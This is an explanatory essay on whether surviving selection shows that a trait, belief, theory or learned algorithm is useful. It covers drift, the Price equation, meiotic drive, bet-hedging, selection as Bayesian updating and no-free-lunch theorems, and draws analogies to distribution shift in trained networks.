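# Does survival show usefulness? What evolution selects for, and how far the comparison with learned algorithms holds

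## The claim, the objection and the terms

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because individuals with those traits leave more or fewer descendants than others do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and later writers applied it to customs, scientific theories, immune cells and computer programs. People who use the idea usually infer that any organ, habit, belief or program that has survived selection must be useful, because selection would have removed anything useless.

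The objection is that selection rewards only success in the environment where it took place. A survivor may do badly in a different environment, even if it survived for a long time in the old one.

The human taste for sugar and fat offers support for both. Calories were scarce for hunter-gatherers, and a person who craved sweet and fatty food got more of them. In a passage quoted on LessWrong's *Evolution* page, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything those ancestors could find. People who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not begin to find lettuce delicious. A defender of the claim can correctly say that this craving fed people for a very long time and would still help someone lost in a forest, but most people who have the craving today live near a supermarket.

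### How selection works

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out. Individuals differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Darwin's example was a wolf with long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey and leaves long-legged pups. All three conditions matter. For example, if the wolf had long legs only because it was well fed and could not pass them on, the next generation would start again from the old length. The objection rests on the qualification "in different environments", which is already part of the textbook statement.

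Outside biology, "selection" means any process in which some variants persist or multiply more than others because of how they perform. Fitness is the number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, relative to its rivals, in a given environment. Many philosophers read this as an expected number, so that a lucky variant does not count as a fit one. The arithmetic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* entry gives it, is short. A variant's share of the next generation is

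p′ = p × w / w̄

where p is its present share, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness of the population. Two variants that start level, with fitness 1.1 and 1.0, stand at about 52 and 48 per cent one generation later.

When individuals meet different situations, w is an average over those situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a plant variant leaves 1.2 times as many seeds as its rival on dry ground and 0.7 times as many on wet ground. If nine tenths of the plants are on dry ground, the variant's relative fitness is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.15, and it spreads. If the water table rises until only three tenths are on dry ground, its relative fitness falls to 0.85 and it declines, even though the variant itself has not changed.

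Variants can also spread without performing better, through drift, which is change in their frequency by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry explains it with blindfold draws from an urn of coloured balls. The smaller the sample, the more its proportions tend to differ from the urn's. Ten draws from a big urn that is half red and half blue give seven or more of one colour about a third of the time. Small populations therefore drift more. Biologists have argued since the 1950s over a land snail, *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells are mostly yellow in some places and mostly pink or brown in others. Yellow may be the fitter colour where it predominates, or it may have become common by chance. The definition of drift is disputed, but on any of the usual definitions a trait can be universal in a population without ever having benefited any of its members.

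The environment is everything that determines which variants persist, including rivals, neighbours and the changes an organism makes to its own surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* article takes two examples of such changes from Lewontin: beavers build the ponds they live in, and the first photosynthetic organisms filled the air with oxygen. So a variant can undo the conditions of its own success without any outside event.

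An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for earlier bearers. To show that an existing trait is useful in this way, one has to show first that selection, rather than drift or some side effect of growth, produced it, and second that what it did in the past still helps. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for taking the first step too easily, a habit they called the "adaptationist program". The objection about changed environments concerns the second step, and it would still apply even if every trait were an adaptation.

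### Selection and training in computers

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. An engineer might start with a hundred random antenna designs, score each in a simulator, replace the worse half with altered or recombined copies of the better half, and repeat this for thousands of rounds. The evaluator is whatever assigns the scores, such as code, a person or another model, and it makes up most of the candidates' environment. The search needs scores that give partial credit to candidates that fall short of the best solution. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, contrasts a thief guessing a four-digit bank code with a farmer looking for the best dose of fertiliser. The thief learns nothing from a near miss and may have to try all 10,000 numbers, while the farmer can keep adjusting the dose in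 the direction that raises yields.

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers write the formula and the training routine, and training sets the parameter values. A learned algorithm is a procedure that the network comes to carry out through this training, such as a method for sorting photographs or adding two numbers. Because nobody wrote the procedure by hand, researchers who want to know it have to work it out from the trained network.

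Most training uses gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each parameter how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moves all of them at once:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

Then it repeats the step on further examples. It needs only one network, not a population of competing ones. Cziko illustrates the difference with a locked door. A person can open it by trying ten keys in turn, which is selection, or by pushing a soft brass blank into the lock and filing it where the lock leaves marks, which he calls instruction. He classed backpropagation, the usual way of computing those slopes, as instruction. He also noted that a method that only moves uphill can stop on a low peak when there is a higher one elsewhere.

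Selected and trained systems can both do badly on new cases, for two different reasons. Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of past cases at the cost of performance on new ones. A spam filter trained on only three messages from people called Kevin, all of them spam, may learn to block everyone called Kevin. It will then do badly on new mail even if mail in general has not changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was selected or trained and those in which people use it. If spammers change their vocabulary next year, a filter that had learned the old vocabulary well will start to miss their messages. The candy bar is a case of distribution shift, and Yudkowsky describes it that way, as a point that was not in the "training dataset" of the taste buds.

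### Four meanings of "useful"

Much of the quarrel over survival and usefulness comes from the word "useful", which covers at least four things.

"Useful" can mean that a trait helps its bearer, as long legs help the wolf, but the trait may not help whoever does the selecting. LessWrong describes a breeder who wants more eggs and in each generation breeds from the hens that lay the most. Those may be the dominant hens, which benefit from pecking their way to the top at the others' expense. Their descendants peck each other to death unless they are caged separately, which ruins the breeder's plan.

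Usefulness can mean that a variant helps its own copying. Ordinarily, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given offspring. Some genes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, an effect called meiotic drive, and can spread without helping the animal reproduce. Such a gene may even harm the species, and in principle it can drive the species to extinction.

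A trait can serve the purpose of a designer or user without benefiting the organism that has it. Breeders kept flat-faced dogs because buyers liked the look, but many of the dogs struggle to breathe.

Last, a belief or a perception can be useful in the sense that it represents the world correctly. Here the psychologist Donald Campbell had an example from his own family. The pattern of variation, selection, reproduction and splitting into new lineages, he remarked, described the Appalachian Bible-belt churches of his grandfather, uncle and cousins just as well as it described science. Where churches split over doctrine, the branches cannot all be right, yet several may flourish for generations. (Whether selection at least tends to favour true beliefs is a separate argument, with its own mathematics.)

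Switching between these meanings makes the claim look safer than it is. The biologist C. H. Waddington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defined the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". On that definition, "the fittest leave most offspring" is true whatever happens, and so is "what selection favoured was good at getting copied". But people who defend an old custom or a high-scoring program also mean that it does people some good, or that it is right, and neither follows from the definition.

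### Campbell's general theory

Campbell also supplied the most ambitious theory behind the claim. In a 1960 paper, he argued that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", and to every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment. He restated the argument in his last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997). He reasoned roughly that if foresight guided a discovery all the way, the guiding knowledge already existed, and to that extent nothing was gained. Real gains in knowledge must therefore come from tries that go beyond foresight. The tries that succeed are as blind when they are made as the ones that fail, and the environment separates them. The process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a means of preserving and reproducing what was selected.

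People look, think and ask instead of trying things blindly until something works. Campbell answered that these are shortcuts. A person who sees a cliff, for example, doesn't have to discover it by falling. But the eye is itself a product of earlier blind variation, and Campbell held that each shortcut also involves trial and error, as when a person tries out ideas mentally instead of acting on them.

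The weak point is "blind". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, grants that Campbell never defined the word precisely, and Simonton is the theory's chief proponent. He also admits that he was wrong to equate it with "random" in his own earlier work. The thief who tries bank codes in order from 0000 upward is perfectly systematic and has no idea which one will work. Simonton's repair is to measure how "sighted" a try is:

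s = p × u × v

Here p is the initial probability of producing the idea, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, each between 0 and 1. A locksmith scores 1 if she takes the right key at once because she knows the lock. A stranger who grabs the same key by luck scores 0 because v = 0, even though the door opens. This formula is much clearer than anything in Campbell, but it has not ended the dispute. The psychologist Robert Sternberg once likened the theory to a "conventional religious faith".

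Cziko, who is sympathetic to the theory, addresses the complaint that it is true by definition. He thinks it can be stated so that evidence could refute it, but he finds that its strongest form is false. His clearest counterexample is backpropagation, which can fit a network to a complicated task without any selection among variants. He falls back on the claim that any such mechanism must itself have originated through earlier selection. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim because it no longer explains how a given system acquired its fit.

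Campbell's theory gives less support than one might expect to the claim that survivors are useful, as Campbell acknowledged. He wrote that eyes are adaptive "in the normal ecology within which they evolved", which is the same qualification the objector makes. He noted that Portuguese descends from Latin by a process much like the formation of species, yet is in no way adapted to Portugal; Romanian would do as well there with a dozen or so loan-words for the cork harvest. He also thought that an analogy with evolution could not justify scientific beliefs, because so many of the pressures on what scientists publish, teach and believe are unrelated to truth or work against it. Cziko lists "a fairly stable environment" among the conditions under which selection reliably produces fit. The two sides therefore agree on more than they seem to, but how much change a survivor can withstand, and of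 what kind, remains open.

### Where evidence can come from

Answering that requires more than definitions. A proof about selection shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any real population meets them, and formal models of belief and perception have the same limit. Field studies record changes in the wild, including a butterfly population that died out, but nobody can repeat those events under the same conditions. Laboratory biologists can come close by starting many populations from one ancestor and changing a single condition, though they have to use small organisms in simple surroundings. With programs found by evolutionary search, researchers often have the evaluator's code and can compare what it rewarded with what its author wanted. Trained networks allow the most direct test, because an experimenter can hold the network fixed, change the inputs and count the errors.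 That count does not show whether networks and organisms fail for the same reasons. Finding that out requires comparing gradient descent with natural selection step by step.

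## What the mathematics of selection guarantees

### The Price equation

George Price was a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory in London. In 1970 he published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait value and w is the number of offspring it leaves. A bar means an average, so w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait from parents to offspring. Δz is the difference in trait value between one parent and the average of its own offspring, and E means "average over all parents". Cov is the covariance, the average of the products w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when parents with high trait values tend to leave more offspring.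 *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term.

Four beetles with horns 1, 1, 2 and 2 millimetres long leave 1, 1, 1 and 3 offspring, and each offspring has the same horn length as its parent. The parents' average horn length is 1.5 millimetres. Two of the six offspring have 1-millimetre horns and four have 2-millimetre horns, so their average is 1.667, a rise of 0.167. The equation gives the same result. The average of w × z, offspring number times horn length, is (1 + 1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.5, and the product of the averages is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing that by the average of 1.5 offspring gives 0.167. The transmission term is zero because offspring match their parents.

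The transmission term matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents. If the offspring of the long-horned beetles grew horns of only 1.75 millimetres, that term would be (−0.25 − 0.75)/4 = −0.25, which would exactly cancel the covariance. Selection would be as strong as before, but the average horn length would stay at 1.5 millimetres.

The covariance also includes luck. The two long-horned beetles have identical horns, but one left three offspring and the other left one. If both had left one, the average would not have changed. To remove chance from the selection term, Gardner replaces each beetle's actual number of offspring with the number expected across all possible outcomes. Four beetles and one generation are too little data to estimate that number.

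Critics complain that the Price equation is true of every population and therefore empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form, and notes that he had himself called the equation a mathematical tautology without meaning it as an insult. Gardner adds that a child learning football needs to know that the aim is to outscore the other team. These are fair defences of the equation as a definition of selection, but they don't help anyone infer from it that a particular survivor is useful, because an identity that holds for every trait cannot single out the useful ones.

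It also covers only one step. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that the Price equation cannot be iterated from average values alone, because the next step depends on the whole distribution of the trait. The beetles' next generation would require six new offspring counts, and in a different year the covariance might be negative.

A real guarantee of improvement needs more assumptions. Let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative, so selection alone can never lower average fitness. This is a version of what the statistician R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. If the four beetles passed on their fitness unchanged, average fitness would rise from 1.5 to 2. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, extends the result to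 populations with mutation:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(w × τ)/w̄

where τ is the average effect that mutations have on the fitness of a given parent's offspring. The mutation part will be negative if most mutations do harm, and it can outweigh the selection part. Iacovacci's proof also requires every type to keep the same fitness from one generation to the next. So the theorem that comes closest to "selection makes things better" assumes a constant environment, and that is the assumption the objector disputes.

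### Traits that spread with useful ones

A covariance does not reveal causes. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) explains, a high trait value might cause high fitness, high fitness might cause the high trait value, or a third factor might cause both. Well-fed stags could have both large antlers and many fawns even if the antlers did not help them reproduce.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the point with a toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, and balls of several sizes and colours inside. Shaking it lets only the smallest balls reach the base. If the smallest balls are all green, the base fills with green balls. Sober would say there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through. *The causal pie model* gives a biological version. Predators overlook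 small mice, and the gene that makes a mouse small also gives it green eyes, while large mice have blue ones. Green eyes then become common exactly as fast as small bodies do, although eye colour has no effect on survival or breeding.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that selection can make this distinction. They argued that if two traits always occur together, whatever selects one selects the other, and there is no fact about which of them mattered. Sober answers that biologists draw the distinction all the time, usually under the name "correlation of characters". The disagreement is about what would have happened to combinations of traits that never existed. For mice, an experimenter can settle it by breeding small mice with blue eyes and counting how many the predators catch. That seems to me a sufficient answer for living animals, but Fodor still has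 a point, because the answer comes from the experiment and not from the original population's record of survival.

 For an old custom or an extinct animal, nobody can run that experiment.

### Useful mutations that vanish and useless ones that spread

A new mutation begins in a single individual, which may die young or happen not to pass it on. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

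The reasoning is short. Let P be the chance that the line of descent from one copy lasts. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s, this gives

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

Taking logarithms of both sides and using ln(1 − P) ≈ −P − P²/2, which is accurate for small P, gives P ≈ 2s.

A variant's absence from a population is poor evidence that it was useless, because even a mutation with a large advantage will probably disappear. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation but gives only a 6 per cent chance of fixation. Mutations that do reach fixation take 2 ln(N)/s generations on average, where N is the population size and s is the advantage, or 768 generations in this example if the population is 100,000.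 The chance of fixation is much lower for a gene that gives a 5 per cent advantage only to animals that carry a certain other gene. While just 1 per cent of the population has that other gene, the average advantage is 0.05 per cent and the chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent.

Useless variants can also take over. In a population with N copies of a gene, all equally fit, each copy has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later copies. A new neutral mutation therefore takes over with probability 1/N. With 1,000 copies, that is 0.1 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage.

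Whether a surviving mutation is likely to be useful then depends on how often each kind of mutation arises. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 new mutations are neutral and one has a 1 per cent advantage. In the population with 1,000 copies, an average of 0.5 neutral mutations reach fixation for every 0.02 useful ones, a ratio of 25 to 1. With 100,000 copies, the neutral figure drops to 0.005, and useful mutations outnumber neutral ones by 4 to 1. The proportions are invented, but they show how a mutation that everyone carries could be probably neutral in a small population and probably useful in a large one. Iacovacci, following the geneticist Michael Lynch, holds that non-adaptive forces shape most evolutionary change at the molecular level.

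Drift weakens the inference from survival to usefulness much more for a single change in a gene than for an organ such as the eye. It can easily fix one neutral change, but it has no tendency to fix hundreds of changes that together make a lens, a retina and the muscles to move them.

### A survivor that harms its carriers

Meiotic drive, which geneticists also call segregation distortion, can spread a gene that harms its carriers.

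Suppose that an animal with one copy of such a gene passes it to 90 per cent of its offspring instead of 50, and that carriers leave 30 per cent fewer offspring than other animals. While the gene is rare, almost every carrier has just one copy. The gene's frequency in the next generation is then

p′ ≈ p × 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26p

If a gene passes to 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring instead of the usual half, but carriers have only 70 per cent as many offspring as non-carriers, the gene at first becomes 26 per cent more common each generation, because (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × 0.7 = 1.26. It could still spread at first if it reduced its carriers' offspring by up to 44 per cent.

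If two copies of the gene do no more harm than one, the gene spreads until every animal has it. No animal is then at a disadvantage relative to the others, but each leaves 30 per cent fewer offspring than its ancestors without the gene did. The original version cannot easily return, because an animal that carries both versions passes the original to only a tenth of its offspring. In the Price equation, with animals as the units, the selection term is negative throughout the gene's spread, but the transmission term is positive and larger in size. The t haplotype in house mice is a real example. Males with one copy pass it to most of their offspring, and many embryos that inherit two copies die.

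### Wet years and dry years

The driving gene does harm even in a constant environment. In a changing environment, a variant can also be useful for a long time and then lose. The earlier plant example averaged fitness over wet and dry ground because some plants lived on each at the same time. A dry year affects every plant at once, so the yearly fitness values have to be multiplied instead.

In a hypothetical population, specialists each leave 2.0 offspring in a wet year and 0.1 in a dry one, while generalists leave 1.2 and 1.0. The two types start in equal numbers. Each wet year multiplies the ratio of specialists to generalists by 2.0/1.2, so after ten wet years the ratio is about 165 and specialists make up 99.4 per cent of the population. Each dry year that follows divides the ratio by ten, so the specialists' share falls to 94.3 per cent after one dry year, 62.3 after two and 14.2 after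 three.

Someone who visited after the tenth wet year would find almost nothing but specialists, and would be right to say that they had outdone the generalists every year. (Bacteria kept for thousands of generations in constant conditions can specialise too, and biologists have measured how much.)

To see who wins in the long run, let p be the fraction of wet years. The logarithm of the ratio changes each year by an average of

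p × ln(2.0/1.2) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1/1.0) = 0.511p − 2.303(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 2.303/2.814, or about 0.82. If fewer than about 82 per cent of years are wet, the generalist eventually wins, whatever order the wet and dry years come in.

The ordinary average of offspring numbers misleadingly puts the specialist ahead as soon as 53 per cent of years are wet. Success over many years depends instead on the geometric mean, the steady yearly growth that would lead to the same final number. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the yearly offspring numbers and converting the result back from a logarithm. With 80 per cent wet years, the figures are as follows.

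| Variant | Wet year | Dry year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Mixed | 1.6 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.29 |

Half of the mixed variant's seeds grow into specialists and half into generalists, whichever kind the parent was. This variant beats the other two, although half of its seeds are the worse type for the weather in any given year. Biologists call it bet-hedging when a lineage accepts a lower average in exchange for less variation between years. Many desert plants do something similar by leaving part of their seed dormant even when the rain is good, which would look wasteful to anyone who judged it on one wet year.

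Now suppose the specialist leaves no offspring at all in a dry year. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no number of wet years can compensate. The specialist loses in the long run if dry years happen at all, but this may take many years. If one year in a hundred is dry, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of fifty wet years in a row is about 61 per cent. By then the specialist would, in theory, outnumber the generalist by more than 100 billion to one. In any real population the generalists would probably have died out, so the first dry year would end the whole population.

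### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses when evidence comes in. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times its likelihood (the probability it gave to what was observed), divided by the average likelihood over all the hypotheses. What biologists call the replicator equation, p′ = p × w / w̄, gives a variant's share of the next generation. It is the same formula, with the variant's share in place of the hypothesis's probability and its fitness in place of the likelihood. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

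The two plants correspond exactly to two forecasters. A confident one gives every year a 95.7 per cent chance of being wet, and a cautious one gives it 57.4 per cent. After a wet year, Bayes' theorem multiplies trust in the confident forecaster, relative to the cautious one, by 5/3. After a dry year it divides that relative trust by ten. The ratio of the plants' numbers changes by the same factors. If 80 per cent of years are in fact wet, the cautious forecaster ends up with all the trust, even though 80 is closer to 95.7 than to 57.4, because the confident forecaster loses so much in each dry year, to which he had given only a 4.3 per cent chance. Shalizi's theorems show more generally that selection drives a population over time towards the types with the highest long-run fitness, and that the population loses diversity on the way.

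The correspondence is most useful for understanding hypotheses that no evidence has tested. A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. Similarly, selection cannot favour a variant that never arose, so the winner is at most the best of those present. If two hypotheses gave the same probability to everything observed so far, the evidence does not change their relative probabilities. Harper notes the biological equivalent, that any mixture of equally fit types keeps the same proportions.

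Suppose that a tenth of the wet-year specialists belong to a hardier strain, which also leaves 2.0 offspring in wet years but 0.9 in dry ones. However many wet years follow, the hardier strain remains a tenth of the specialists, apart from drift. The first dry year makes the two strains equally common. Until then, their proportions held no information about drought, however long selection had acted. This is the mathematical form of the objection about changed environments, and it applies equally to a hypothesis, a plant and a program.

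Selection matches Bayesian updating only in part. A plant's fitness may depend on which plants surround it, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe it, so both Harper and Shalizi treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. Including mutation takes a further step. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, starts from the same match, and *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) explains how it extends to filtering, the method radar systems use to track aircraft. Filtering alternates between predicting where the target has moved and correcting the prediction with a new observation. Mutation corresponds to the predicted movement and selection to the correction.

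Iacovacci thinks that calling evolution "learning" claims too much, because the simple match holds only for selection without mutation in infinite populations, and because many other growth processes have the same form. He prefers to see each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the untreated control and the mutant offspring as the treated case. This view addresses causes, which a covariance alone does not. But it too assumes a static environment, and neither view solves the problem of the hardier strain. Mutation could create such a strain and drift could make it common, but neither process would be responding to droughts that had not yet happened.

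### No free lunch

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked whether success in past cases gives any reason to expect success in new ones. In the 1990s, the physicist David Wolpert gave this problem a mathematical form in the no-free-lunch theorems. Broadly, according to these theorems, all methods of search or learning perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight.

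Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Every morning someone predicts whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. A method that predicts tomorrow will be like today therefore does no better, on average across the eight histories, than one that predicts the opposite.

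For search, the theorem compares any two methods a and b after the same number m of trials:

sum over all f of performance(a, f, m) = sum over all f of performance(b, f, m)

Here f gives each candidate a score, and the sum runs over every such function from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of possible scores. The theorem covers search methods that never try the same candidate twice. These include evolutionary algorithms that use a record of what they have tried to avoid repeats, and a search that always moves towards worse scores.

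The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that the uniform assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, the first two bowls give no information about the third, so no method can learn from them.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which the result still holds for a limited set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a scoring function, it must also contain every function made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates. Few realistic sets meet this condition. A field that yields well with 50 kilograms of fertiliser will yield about as well with 51, and shuffling the yields among the doses would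 destroy that pattern. Wherever similar candidates must get fairly similar scores, the condition fails and some methods can do better than others.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that real problems share structure. It measures structure by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce the data. Real datasets can be compressed in this way, unlike almost all data drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though such tables have none of the spatial patterns of a photograph, so a general bias towards simple patterns seems to have been enough.

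Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but argues that this helps a method only if the non-uniformity suits it. He proves a similar theorem that averages over all possible distributions of problems, so a method that does better on some distributions must do worse on others. He considers an appeal to simplicity to be another assumption about the world. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that a free lunch exists if simpler problems are more likely, but finds its size "somewhat limited".

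Wolpert's best example is a scientist who tests several methods on held-back data and then picks the one that did worst. Wolpert doesn't recommend this, but no theorem shows that it is a mistake without some assumption about how the tests relate to future problems. The usual reply refutes the claim that all methods are equally good in practice, but anyone who relies on it still has to say which regularities will persist.

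The theorems do not support the objector either. Under the uniform average, a candidate picked for past success does exactly as well on new cases as one picked for past failure. Survivors do worse than their rivals in a new environment only for a particular reason, such as the specialist's poor yield in dry years. Someone who recommends the specialist because of its ten good years is forecasting rain, and the plant's record supports that forecast only by showing that those ten years were wet. There are also formal limits on which functions an evolving population can learn at all.

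## Whether selection favours true beliefs and accurate perception

A false belief can help the person who holds it, so selection could favour useful beliefs without favouring true ones. But many philosophers have expected truth and usefulness to go together. In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions are persistently wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An induction is an inference from past cases to new ones, such as expecting the next red berry to taste like the last one. Quine wanted to explain why people's instinctive sense of similarity works so well for prediction. He did not claim to have justified induction, because the biology he relied on also depends on it.

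Quine also limited the claim. Sorting by colour helps someone looking for fruit but is of little use to physicists. Colour, he wrote, is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". His argument therefore covers only the kinds of prediction that our ancestors' lives depended on.

### From survival to reliability

In 1988 the philosopher Richard Feldman examined a step-by-step version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

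1. True beliefs help a creature survive more than false ones do.
2. A reliable way of forming beliefs, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs, therefore helps more than an unreliable one.
3. Reliable ways of forming beliefs are rational, so selection favours rational ones.
4. Humans evolved, so humans form their beliefs rationally.

Feldman rejected the conclusion. He argued that even if rational methods are advantageous, humans may lack them, because the right mutation may never have arisen or may have died out by chance. He also denied that selection must favour reliable methods.

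True beliefs help more than false ones in many cases, but not always. A hunter who believes that a spirit in the rapids drowns swimmers is as likely to stay out of the water as one who understands currents. His mistake does him no harm until he acts on it in some other way, for example by offering the spirit food and then swimming because he thinks it will spare him.

The link between reliability and rationality depends on the environment, since the rule "red berries are safe" may be reliable in one valley and deadly in the next.

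Stephen Stich argued that even if true beliefs help an animal survive, selection need not favour the methods that most reliably produce them. He pointed out that a very cautious rule can be wrong most of the time and still be fitter than an accurate one, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rustles in the grass come from a predator. A careful animal judges 98 of them correctly: it recognises four of the predators, misses one, and flees once from the wind. A jumpy animal takes every rustle for a predator and is wrong 95 times. If each escape uses one unit of energy and missing a predator does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, the careful animal loses the equivalent of 1,005 units and the jumpy one loses 100. The jumpy rule is fitter whenever missing a predator does more harm than 95 escapes.

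Stich also discussed experiments in which John Garcia gave rats a distinctive food or drink and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterwards. If they believed anything about the cause of their illness, they were mistaken. Outside a laboratory, though, a rat that feels sick has usually eaten something bad, and it loses little by avoiding a harmless food.

The careful animal does badly because it acts on its best guess and ignores the stakes. A third animal could correctly put the chance of a predator at 5 per cent and flee anyway, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units is worse than the certain loss of one unit from fleeing. It would do as well as the jumpy animal, and if predators became very rare it could stop running. Stich's example therefore shows that selection can favour false beliefs in creatures that can't separate how likely a danger is from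 how bad it would be, but not that accurate beliefs are a handicap for creatures that can.

Inaccurate perception may also help an animal survive. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and so survives more often. The comment adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision make it easier to tell things apart. The error helps Peacocke's animal as long as it only has to run from predators. If the animal uses the same sense of distance to jump across streams, it will misjudge the jumps.

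### Scientific theories as survivors

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen used selection to explain why current scientific theories succeed. He argued that scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the remaining ones is no surprise. He was answering the many philosophers who had argued that this success would be a miracle unless the theories were at least approximately true. He compared the theories to mice that run from cats. Mice run because those that did not run left no descendants, and this explanation does not require that a mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy.

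Peter Lipton and others replied that this explains why scientists hold successful theories but not why any particular theory is successful. Suppose a choir admits only people who pass a test in sight-reading. The test explains why everyone in the choir can sight-read, but to explain why Maria, one of its members, can do so, we would have to look at her lessons.

Selection on past results also does not explain why a theory should go on succeeding. When Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a Paris prize in 1818, one of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel's theory had not been selected for predicting the spot, because nobody had used that observation to choose between theories.

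Someone who believes the theory is true can offer an explanation here, but so can someone who believes only that it describes a regularity that holds beyond the cases tested. Van Fraassen said that the surviving theories were those that "latched on to actual regularities in nature", but that doesn't settle how far a regularity extends. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of demanding tests, yet it left about 43 seconds of arc per century in the movement of Mercury's orbit unexplained, which Einstein's theory later accounted for. Engineers still use Newton's theory for bridges, where its errors are far too small to matter.

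### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

The psychologist Donald Hoffman goes much further than Stich. According to his interface theory of perception, what people see is like a computer desktop, whose icons let them use files without showing anything about the circuits inside. Even space and time may be part of the desktop rather than the world behind it. Hoffman and Singh (2012) start from the fact that fitness depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. The same carcass is worth a lot to a hungry lion, less to a full one and nothing to a rabbit.

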